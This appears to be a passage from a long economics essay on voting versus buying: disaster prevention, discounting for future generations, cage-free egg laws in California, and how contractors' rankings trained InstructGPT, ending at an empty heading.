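The reported saving is about $15 per dollar spent on prevention. The estimate is imprecise, since the standard error alone would allow a saving of about $1.60 to $13 over one election cycle, though even the low figure exceeds the dollar spent. The government had probably also chosen the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the average one.

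### Why relief wins votes

The usual explanation is that voters judge politicians after the event. Relief reaches people who have just lost something, and they know who sent it. To give a president credit for prevention, a voter would have to compare the flood she saw with the worse one that would have happened without the levee, and the president who funded it may have left office by then.

Healy and Malhotra found only partial support for this account. Voters did not reward large preparedness projects more than small ones, and they did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Relief in the election year won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, so forgetting was not the main problem either. Clearing debris is easy to see, yet it won no votes. Voters apparently rewarded money paid to people like themselves. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending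 was paid this way, which is too little to show whether voters would reward prevention if it were too. The study did not measure news coverage, which may matter a good deal.

Results from a programme called Project Impact suggest that publicity may help disaster prevention win votes. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and residents in planning for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in their counties than elsewhere. However, FEMA had chosen the communities, so they may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme on the day of the 2001 Nisqually earthquake near Seattle, where it was credited with limiting the damage.

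### Short memories for the economy

Voters seem to forget economic growth more quickly than disaster relief. In *Partisan Biases in Economic Accountability*, Bartels (2007) extended his earlier work with Christopher Achen and examined the 14 presidential elections from 1952 to 2004. Each extra percentage point of income growth in the election year raised the vote margin of the president's party by about 3.6 points. Growth in the third year of the term had perhaps half that effect, and growth in the second year was "utterly forgotten".

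This matters because a president can then gain by timing a boom for an election year, even if people are no better off over the whole term. Bartels found that incomes had grown faster under Democratic presidents overall but faster under Republicans in election years, and he argued that this had helped Republicans win. But he had only fourteen elections to study and could not tell whether the Republican timing was skill or luck.

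In 2014 Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz reported experiments suggesting that many people do not intend to judge a term by its final year. Participants said they wanted to weigh the whole term, but used growth in the final year because that figure was easier to find. They relied on it less when the researchers presented growth over the whole term in a convenient form.

### Do voters really undervalue prevention?

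Voters might have a good reason not to reward a politician for prevention even if they want more of it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. Rational voters in the model know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but usually re-elect them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a fifth of politicians always build levees to enrich friendly contractors. The rest are honest and build only when a levee is needed, which is half the time. Voters cannot tell which levees are needed. Of 100 incumbents, 20 dishonest and 40 honest ones build, so a third of the builders are dishonest, compared with a fifth of untested challengers. Voters who want honest leaders therefore vote against builders. Honest incumbents foresee this and stop building. Only dishonest incumbents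 still build, so voters have even more reason to reject builders.

Other critics question whether voters are as irrational as Achen and Bartels claimed. The pair argued that voters punish presidents for events beyond anyone's control, including shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916. Fowler and Hall (2018), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, checked every fatal shark attack in American history against elections from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. They also found that the original method was likely to show an apparent effect even in places with no attacks. Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed sharks sway elections in general. According to JOP Blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, further reanalysis suggests that earlier findings on tornadoes, droughts and floods were also false or exaggerated.

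These corrections do little to weaken Healy and Malhotra's main result. The study found that voters rewarded the government's response to disasters, but it found no clear penalty for the damage itself.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) offers a more direct challenge. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and only 20% would do the opposite. Support for each fell a little, by similar amounts, after people read arguments for the other.

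The researchers also described governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In real votes, voters passed 9 of 11 prevention measures that state legislatures had put on the ballot, compared with 75% of all measures put on the ballot by legislatures.

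The survey and the county data may both be right. Gilens and colleagues told respondents exactly what each governor had done, which few voters know in a real election. They also described relief as a general policy, while the relief that won votes in Healy and Malhotra's data was money paid to individuals. A flooded family might prefer prevention and still reward the president at the polls for a cheque. If so, the problem is partly that voters know too little about the government's record, and better reporting could correct some of it. Politicians may be misinformed too. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

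### Federal prevention money since 2025

FEMA's main prevention programme, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), pays for projects such as flood barriers before a disaster strikes. It recently came close to ending. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) reports that applicants requested $15.7 billion from the programme's first four funding rounds, over three times the amount available. FEMA selected $4.6 billion of projects but had formally committed only about $1 billion by late March 2026.

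FEMA cancelled its disaster mitigation program BRIC in April 2025, calling it "wasteful and ineffective". CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026) reports objections from both parties and calculates that two-thirds of the counties that lost funding had voted for President Trump in 2024. A group of states sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful. In March 2026, after a second order, FEMA invited applications for $1 billion in funding.

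In April 2026, FEMA announced over $137 million in further funding for more than 50 projects, according to Maui Now's *FEMA approves millions to support disaster mitigation projects, grid upgrades in Hawaiʻi* (2026). The NonProfit Times' *Cities, Nonprofits Can Apply For Federal Disaster Mitigation Programs* (2026) reports nearly $180 million more in September. Lawrence's *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (2026) reports that by early November the agency was offering $400 million to reduce flooding and had awarded nearly $900 million in grants that mixed recovery with prevention. Judging by the county studies, a president could expect to lose few votes by cutting BRIC. State governments and a court reversed the cut before voters could do so in a national election.

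### What house prices register

A homeowner can lose money from a distant flood as soon as she tries to sell. Suppose buyers expect a flood to do $100,000 of damage to her house in 30 years, and mark down future money by 5% a year, their *discount rate*. The house is then worth about $23,100 less today:

100,000 / 1.05^30 ≈ 23,100

Selling in five years does not help her, because her buyer will by then deduct about $29,500 from the price, which is equivalent to $23,100 today. She therefore has a reason to support a sea wall that she will never need, whereas a president gets little credit for building it.

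Economists disagree about whether real buyers look this far ahead. In 2019 Asaf Bernstein, Matthew Gustafson and Ryan Lewis reported that American homes exposed to rising seas sold for about 7% less than similar homes the same distance from the beach. The gap was about 4% even for homes the sea was not expected to reach for almost a century. Rents showed no such gap, which suggests the exposed homes were not simply worse places to live. Buyers who did not plan to live in the home accounted for much of the discount.

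The following year, Justin Murfin and Matthew Spiegel reported little or no effect. Coastal land is sinking in some places and rising in others, so the sea will reach two homes of the same elevation at different times. They used this difference to avoid confusing flood risk with other features of low-lying homes. But buyers may know how high a house stands without knowing how fast the land is sinking, so the result could reflect ignorance of the risk rather than indifference to it.

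Subsidised insurance also weakens the price signal. If the government keeps a premium $600 a year below the cost of the true risk and a buyer expects this to last indefinitely, she would pay about $12,000 more for the house, assuming a 5% discount rate. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the median federal flood premium was $689 and would need to reach $1,288 to cover the risk. FEMA has charged new customers rates closer to the risk since 2021, but Congress limits most yearly increases for existing customers to 18%. Congress had ordered faster increases in 2012 but retreated in 2014 after homeowners protested, so pressure from voters made premiums a weaker signal of flood risk.

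### People not yet born

Future residents influence house prices today because each buyer expects to sell to somebody later, and that chain of sales can extend to people not yet born. But it protects only things that somebody owns and can sell. For everything else, people not yet born depend, as animals do, on what present buyers and voters choose to do for them.

In cost-benefit analysis, the discount rate largely determines how much that is. One million dollars of damage in 100 years counts as:

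1,000,000 / 1.03^100 ≈ $52,000 at 3%

1,000,000 / 1.05^100 ≈ $7,600 at 5%

A government using the higher rate would not spend $10,000 today to prevent the damage. House prices offer some evidence for low rates. In 2015 Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel found that 100-year leases in Britain and Singapore sold for over 10% less than comparable homes owned permanently. People who bought homes permanently paid that difference for the years after a lease would have ended, which implies a discount rate below 2.6%.

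Economists often split the rate into two parts:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of income, and η is the same quantity that set the weights on patients' and cream buyers' dollars. If our descendants are richer, a dollar will do them less good. The other term, δ, discounts their welfare just because it comes later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928. At a δ of 1.5%, suffering a century from now counts about 23% as much as the same suffering today.

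A common defence of discounting is that $52,000 invested at 3% would grow to $1 million in a century, enough to compensate the victims. This is a good reason to compare prevention with other investments. But the victims receive nothing unless somebody sets the money aside and successive governments leave it alone for the whole century.

The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis, recommended a discount rate of 2%, at which a million dollars in 100 years counts as about $138,000 today. The 2003 version, since restored, uses 3% and 7%. At 7%, the same million dollars counts as about $1,150. Agencies may also show results at a lower rate for effects on future generations.

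### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to speak for future generations. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review their work and make recommendations. A body must publish its response and take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of meeting its aims. The commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anyone.

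The best-known test was a proposed motorway around Newport, expected to cost about £1.4 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it at a public inquiry. The inspector recommended building it, but First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it in 2019. He cited the cost and the harm to protected wetlands, so he might have made the same decision without her. Her arguments probably helped make those reasons respectable, but nobody can measure how much.

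The law has been weaker in court. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, calling it "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". Two years later, a committee of the Welsh parliament found that short-term funding still made it hard for public bodies to plan ahead.

The office gives long-term arguments a regular hearing, which neither a market nor an election guarantees. But Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner and provide the budget. The commissioner also has to guess what the future people they represent will need, and those people can never complain if the guess is wrong.

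## Cage-free eggs: what Californians voted for and what they bought

In 2008 and 2018, more than three in five California voters backed laws to give hens more room, while most of the eggs Californians bought came from caged hens. Economists call this difference the *vote-buy gap*.

### Two ballots and the eggs in the shops

Proposition 2, the 2008 law, required that hens have enough space to turn around, lie down and stretch their limbs. Many people took it for a ban on cages, but in 2013 state regulators set the minimum at 116 square inches a bird, so farmers could comply by installing larger cages. Proposition 12, passed in 2018, outlawed cages from 2022. Cage-free hens have perches, nest boxes and somewhere to scratch, though they might never go outdoors.

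Malone (2016) reports that less than 10% of California's egg sales were cage-free or organic before the first vote. Bovay and Sumner (2013) give a national estimate from about that time that cage-free eggs cost $1, or 56%, more a dozen. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) matches results of the second vote from 18,837 precincts with scanner records from 877 shops.

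| | Proposition 2 (2008) | Proposition 12 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 63.5% | about 62% |
| Cage-free share of egg sales | under 10%, including organic | 15% |
| Extra price per dozen | about $1 (national) | $1.37 |
| Vote-buy gap | over 53 points | 47 points |

These are shares of eggs, not people, and large families buy more eggs. But if voters and shoppers were the same people and every cage-free buyer voted for Proposition 12, more than half of the other shoppers must have voted for it too.

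The gap between votes and purchases also appears outside animal welfare. In 1976, Michigan voters approved refundable deposits on drink containers by 64% to 36%, although less than 15% of the beer containers people bought were returnable. But the gap doesn't always appear. Swedish researchers found in 2007 that consumers were no keener to ban genetically modified food than to avoid it themselves.

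### The cookie experiment

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) used real food and money to test whether the same person would buy a product and vote to ban it. Each participant could choose a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Participants then voted, in groups of about five or fifty, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

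In the control condition, about 80% of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban it. Modern Farmer's *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013) reports a theory in the egg industry that voters are more sympathetic to animals than shoppers are. Vegans, for example, can vote on eggs but never buy them. This may explain a little of the gap in California, but it cannot explain why the same people chose the snack and voted to ban it within one session.

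Ignorance explains somewhat more of the gap. Shoppers may believe they are already buying cage-free eggs. In a public survey by Lusk, 59% of those who offered an explanation for the gap gave one of this kind, according to WATTAgNet's *Why don't consumers buy the eggs that they voted for*. The experiment's results with clearer labels gave this idea some support. But Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that even with those labels, the share of people voting for the ban was 15 to 20 points higher than the cage-free share of egg purchases.

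### One hen or thirty million

A shopper changes only her own purchase, while a law changes everybody's. Vukina and colleagues think this explains most of the gap. In their model, each person buys a dozen eggs. Let d be the extra price of cage-free eggs, c what it is worth to a shopper to have one dozen fewer come from caged hens, and N the number of other people buying caged eggs. She will then

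buy cage-free eggs if c > d

support a ban if c(1 + N) > d

If d is $1.37 and c is one cent, she buys the caged eggs but supports any ban that would change at least 137 dozen. Her choices are consistent, because the ban gives her far more of what she wants for the same money.

The model can't be literally right for a whole state. Californians eat about a billion dozen eggs a year, and about 850 million of those dozens would have come from caged hens in 2018. At one cent per dozen, the ban would be worth $8.5 million a year to our shopper alone. Her concern must level off at some point as the number of hens grows.

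The average Californian eats about 25 dozen eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays. Switching to cage-free eggs in 2018 would have cost her about $34 for the year and changed conditions for about one hen. If a ban on eggs from caged hens raised prices by the same amount, she would pay the same $34, but the ban would change conditions for more than 30 million hens.

The advertiser in Buchanan's article who votes to ban billboards is in a similar position. He may think a ban is better for the community, or expect to do better himself once his competitors have to take their billboards down too.

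The precinct data are consistent with this account but only weakly support it. The gap was about 11 points smaller where the share of voters registered with right-leaning parties was 19 points higher, and slightly larger where cage-free eggs cost more. But higher prices would discourage buyers under almost any theory, and conservative precincts would be less likely to vote for the measure whatever their reasons.

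In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) asked over 3,500 people whether they would give money to a cause, support government action on it, or both. Most chose a combination. Between 10% and 25% approved of public action but would not donate, according to AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*. This gap is much smaller than the one for eggs, although the donations were hypothetical, so agreeing to donate cost respondents nothing.

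### Voting as self-expression

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky gave a less flattering explanation in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). In their theory of *expressive voting*, people vote partly to express their values, as they might cheer for a team, because one ballot almost never changes the result.

Suppose a voter would rather not pay the extra $34, all things considered, but gets some satisfaction worth e dollars from voting for kindness to hens. If her vote has a chance π of deciding the election, she votes yes when

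e > 34π

When π, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, is one in a million, satisfaction worth a hundredth of a cent is more than enough reason to vote yes. Millions of people could vote for this reason and pass a law that none of them wants to pay for. In the billboard case, by contrast, the advertiser is glad when the ban passes.

Both theories predict a wider gap in larger groups, because a larger group's decision affects more hens and each vote is less likely to decide the result. Paul and colleagues instead found a wider gap in groups of five than in groups of fifty. This is only weak evidence against the theories. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, a single vote decides the result about 38% of the time in a group of five and 11% of the time in a group of fifty, both far more often than in a California election. And even fifty cookies make almost no difference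 to hens. The experiment does show that a large gap can arise without a large electorate.

Lusk and his co-authors were left with the possibility that people's preferences are more public-minded when they vote and more selfish when they shop. Lusk concedes that this is "perhaps not intellectually satisfying". Buchanan's drinker is an example of such a person, as he votes for prohibition but still visits his bootlegger, and doesn't feel inconsistent.

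A simpler possibility, which has had less attention, is that some voters valued cage-free eggs but by less than the price difference in stores. Allender and Richards estimated in 2010 that Californians would pay 54 cents more for a dozen cage-free eggs. Someone willing to pay that much won't buy them when they cost $1.37 more, and in the sales record she looks the same as a shopper who doesn't care at all. But she might reasonably support a law that she expects to add 39 cents, the upper end of an official forecast for wholesale prices in Arizona. Cage-free eggs may cost less to produce and sell once every farm has to produce them.

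### Which is closer to a considered judgment?

Defenders of purchases as a signal of preference can point out that shoppers see the price, pay it, and can change their minds when they buy eggs again within a week or two. A ballot doesn't show the price per dozen, and a majority can impose the cost on people who need cheap eggs. Poorer voters may not foresee that cost. In a 2020 survey on genetically modified food, Waterfield and colleagues found that people on low incomes supported regulation more strongly than their own willingness to pay would suggest.

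The best argument for the vote is that people were deciding how hens should be treated. A shopper choosing eggs is usually thinking about breakfast, and buying a particular carton cannot change how every farm in the state operates. Voters also had a chance to learn from experience. Proposition 2 had been in force for almost four years when Californians approved the stricter Proposition 12 by nearly the same margin. This is some evidence that they did not regret the first law, though many may not have connected it with the price of eggs.

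Lusk and Norwood came closer to measuring considered judgments by giving people a crash course in modern farming and then having them bid real money for eggs and meat. Faunalytics' *Presentation For The American Dairy Science Association* describes one such experiment with 300 consumers in three cities. Most believed that caged hens suffer, and most would pay extra for cage-free eggs. However, the participants didn't have time to discuss the matter or think about it overnight.

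These results suggest that the vote is closer to people's considered judgment on whether hens should live in cages. The bids and purchases are better evidence of how much people would give up to keep hens out of cages, which the vote doesn't measure.

### Prices and supply after the laws

Mullally and Lusk (2018) estimated that California's egg production and number of hens were each about 35% lower after Proposition 2 than they would otherwise have been, and that shop prices rose by about 22% between 2014 and 2016. Malone and Lusk estimated that wholesale prices rose by between 48 cents and $1.08 a dozen. Carter, Schaefer and Scheitrum (2021) estimated a long-run price rise of 39 cents a dozen, or 14%. Estimates of the yearly loss to consumers range from $25 million to $850 million, or about 60 cents to $21 for each Californian.

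For Proposition 12, Oh and Vukina predicted in 2022 that households would lose $72 million a year, or about $1.80 a person. Fifty-four cents a dozen comes to $13.50 a year for the average egg eater, which would easily cover that loss but not the highest estimated loss from Proposition 2. None of these loss figures includes any value that people place on the treatment of the hens that lay other people's eggs.

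Some of the cost fell on people who had no vote in California. Carter and his colleagues estimated that Proposition 2 raised wholesale prices in the rest of the country by 7 to 10 cents a dozen, as some farms elsewhere converted to supply the state.

### The fight in the courts and in Congress

In May 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to Proposition 12 by five votes to four, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The producers had argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. Under the ruling, states can set standards for food sold within their borders even if it comes from elsewhere.

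In 2025 the federal government sued California, claiming that its egg rules had raised prices and conflicted with a 1970 law on egg inspection. The national average egg price reached $6.22 a dozen that March, according to CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production* (2026), after bird flu had killed millions of hens. A California law that had applied in full since 2022 cannot easily explain a sudden national peak three years later.

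A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the federal government had not shown that the rules harmed it (Law&Crime, *Judge nixes Trump lawsuit against agriculture rules*). On 2 October a judge refused to dismiss the case a second time but let California appeal on whether the federal government has the right to sue (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). A Michigan judge threw out a similar suit the same month.

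Congress could still override part of Proposition 12. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill with a provision that would cancel California's rule on pork (Moynihan, *If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market*, 2026). The version a Senate committee approved in September leaves out that provision, according to IBTimes UK's *I Could Lose My Market* (2026). The two chambers had not agreed on a bill by the end of November.

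### The hens

In November 2026 a judge struck down Arizona's cage-free rule because the state's agriculture department had no authority to make it. A restaurant owner could sue because the rule would have cost him about $3,380 a year. *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule* notes that the ruling did not consider whether hens mind living in cages.

There is some evidence that hens value nests. Cooper and Appleby reported in 2003 that, shortly before laying, hens would work at least as hard to push through a weighted door to a nest as they would to reach food after four hours without eating. This effort is a rough equivalent of willingness to pay. Cage-free barns have their own problems, including hens pecking one another. In 2021, Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared flocks in 16 countries and found that deaths in cage-free barns had fallen as farmers gained experience with them.

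Neither prices nor votes measure the hens' welfare directly. In the model of Vukina and colleagues, c is what a person would give up for the hens, and the hens' welfare does not appear. If Californians forgot about hens, c would fall to zero and the measured benefit of the ban would disappear, though each hen would gain as much from it as before. Other third parties also count only as far as people who can pay or vote care about them, and organised allies help. Arizona's largest egg producer agreed to support a cage-free law only after an animal welfare group began promoting a stricter ballot measure.

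Rater labels can leave animals out in the same way. OpenAI told the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider harm to people, property, the environment and institutions that people rely on. Its published instructions made no separate mention of animals. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, does include the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among the things to weigh. A rater who isn't told to consider animals may still mark down an answer that recommends cruelty to hens, but only if she objects to it herself.

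## The contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers

Contractors who rate AI answers work from a client's instructions, whereas shoppers who buy eggs and citizens who vote on cages decide for themselves what matters. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-documented early case of such rating. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company trained GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet, to do what users asked. ChatGPT, released later that year, used much the same method.

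### Hiring and instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. To screen candidates, OpenAI had them flag sensitive passages and rank answers, then compared their choices with its own researchers'. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time and scored at least 6 on the written replies, though it did not apply these cutoffs strictly.

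Nineteen contractors later answered a survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%. More than half the team did not answer, so these figures are only a rough guide.

When the contractors labelled training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The published instructions, which list harms to consider, come from those final tests. The researchers had not yet worked out when the model should refuse a request, and left that for later. The training labels therefore rewarded something different from what the company ultimately wanted, because of its instructions rather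 than the raters' own opinions.

### From rankings to a reward model

The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. They then ranked several machine-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no new labels.

Each ranking covered between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. If no answers tie, the rankings for all the prompts contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The pairs from one ranking are not all separate opinions, because in a ranking of nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28.

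This caused a practical problem. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model fitted the training data too closely and predicted new choices badly. They got better results by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging over them:

loss for one prompt = −(average over its pairs of ln s(r(preferred) − r(other)))

Here r is the reward score and s is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A pair contributes 0.13 to the average if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because of the averaging, a prompt with nine ranked answers counts no more than a prompt with four.

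In the final stage, the training procedure looked for answers that maximised the score minus a penalty:

r(answer) − β ln(P_tuned(answer) / P_start(answer))

P_start is the probability of the system giving this answer before the final stage, P_tuned is the probability now, and β sets the size of the penalty for the difference. The penalty is about 2.3β for an answer that has become ten times as likely. This discourages the system from drifting toward strange answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training on internet text, because the tuned models had become worse at tasks such as translation.

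### A small model beats a large one

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was first given some examples of good answers. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it was supposed to use only the text supplied. The final stage of training used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

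Most of the judges in these tests had also produced the labels that trained the model. OpenAI therefore hired a second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 people, although both groups were hired through the same two companies. The rankings also account for only part of the headline improvement, since the model had already improved by imitating the contractors' written answers.

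The instructions given to contractors probably caused some side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had encouraged this kind of hedging by telling contractors to reward humility about what is known.

Two contractors judging the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and raters made independent mistakes, each rater would have to be right 84% of the time to produce that figure, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. But the figure would be the same if nobody made mistakes and, for every pair, 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% the other. The agreement rate alone therefore cannot distinguish rater mistakes from differing preferences. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons,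 so it usually could not see whether a second person would have disagreed.

### What a label expresses

Whether disagreement is a mistake depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Under *extension*, a rater judging whether an answer is harmful should decide as the developer would if it had time to look at every case, and the developer may overrule her whenever it disagrees. Under *evidence*, her judgment is a reason to believe something about the facts or about what the public thinks. Under *authority*, her judgment counts because she belongs to a group that represents the public, and it gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks she is wrong.

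| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about public opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire | People who judge as the developer would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | A random, representative sample |
| What disagreement usually means | Error | Error | Real differences | Real differences |
| Suitable question | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Is this medicine dose correct? | Is it offensive to repeat a swear word from a song? | Should it take a side in a political controversy? |

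Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers, wrote their instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. On this reading, a contractor who marks the more helpful answer is applying the company's criterion rather than voting. When the company changed the criterion for the final tests, it expected contractors to change their answers. The instructions therefore reveal more about where the system's goal came from than the number of raters does.

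The researchers wrote that they had trained the model toward the contractors' preferences and also toward their own, as a stand-in for OpenAI's. Customers had influence too, because most of the prompts came from people trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. Over 96% of the data was in English, and the waiting list for access had started with OpenAI employees. A customer might also want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

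Extension describes how OpenAI hired its raters better than it describes all of their work. No instruction sheet can settle which of two poems about a frog is better, and the researchers could not check hundreds of thousands of pairs. Where the instructions gave no answer, contractors relied on their own taste. Coyne also finds the instructions ambiguous. A contractor told to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own view. For borderline cases in the final tests, OpenAI asked contractors which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invites a personal preference. The contractors therefore had some influence over the result, though nobody had chosen them to represent anyone.

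Other developers have given raters more freedom. In a 2022 study, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne classes this study under "evidence". He worries that a company could present its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control, and so appear to share the blame for harm that it alone is responsible for.

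An obvious objection to the authority model is that people cannot have authority over the company that hires them. Coyne answers that governments create agencies and then let them operate independently. The comparison is fair, but the law usually protects an agency's independence, while a developer can discard labels it dislikes without telling anybody.

### How results change with the pool

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The similarity score is 1 when a model spreads its answers across the options exactly as a group does. If everyone in a group chose the first of four ordered options and the model always chose the second, the score would be 0.67. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which was not trained on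 human feedback, with text-davinci-003, which was.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched all four groups less closely, mainly because it usually put over 99% of its probability on a single option, while real groups are divided. It was also relatively closer to liberal and richer Americans. Those groups partly match the contractors in OpenAI's survey, but Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published who rated for its commercial models. The two models also differed in their earlier training, and a tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, showed no such shift. These models are long out of date, and the study is better evidence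 that tuning can change whose opinions a model resembles than that it must favor particular groups.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested the effect of the rater pool more directly. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models on subjects of their choice. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so the data contain some information about how strong their preferences were. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is chance, since random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

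The researchers then simulated panels that each picked one model for everybody in the American sample. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Panels of 100 men tended to choose worse for the whole sample than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people chose well for the sample as a whole, but non-white participants were worse off than under a representative panel, which could not be seen in the overall average. No panel could have picked a model that was most people's first choice, because even the most popular model, shown beside three others picked at random, would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, against 25% by chance.

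OpenAI's 40 contractors were a small panel by this standard. But each ranked answers to several hundred prompts, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants had five or six conversations each. More labels from the same person reduce chance error in measuring her preferences, but they don't make her more typical.

A representative pool of raters is also of limited use if the answers they want aren't among the options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers had mostly written or edited these answers to express different values. Someone struggling with a loss, for example, might want either comfort that draws on faith or a secular reply.

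The researchers placed people and 21 models on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models did in English. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, 15% of the sets included one that leaned traditional. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. A more representative group of raters would not fix the usual arrangement, because raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, like voters whose candidates all come from one party. Zhang and colleagues collected and published 233,319 comparisons using the improved method.

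A still larger dataset, from July 2026, was made without raters. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an international survey of values. AI models turned each person's survey answers into invented requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, making about 500,000 comparisons in total. Training a model on a country's comparisons brought it closer to that country's values, as measured by a separate study, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than under the alternatives tested. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged its answers more typical of their countries.

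The respondents, though, never saw the replies written on their behalf. A program could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the original survey answers, but 78% of the time using the AI-written comparisons, so the conversion lost some of what distinguished respondents from different countries. In Coyne's terms, the dataset is evidence about public opinion, though the evidence is rather indirect.

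### Where the training signal comes from in 2026

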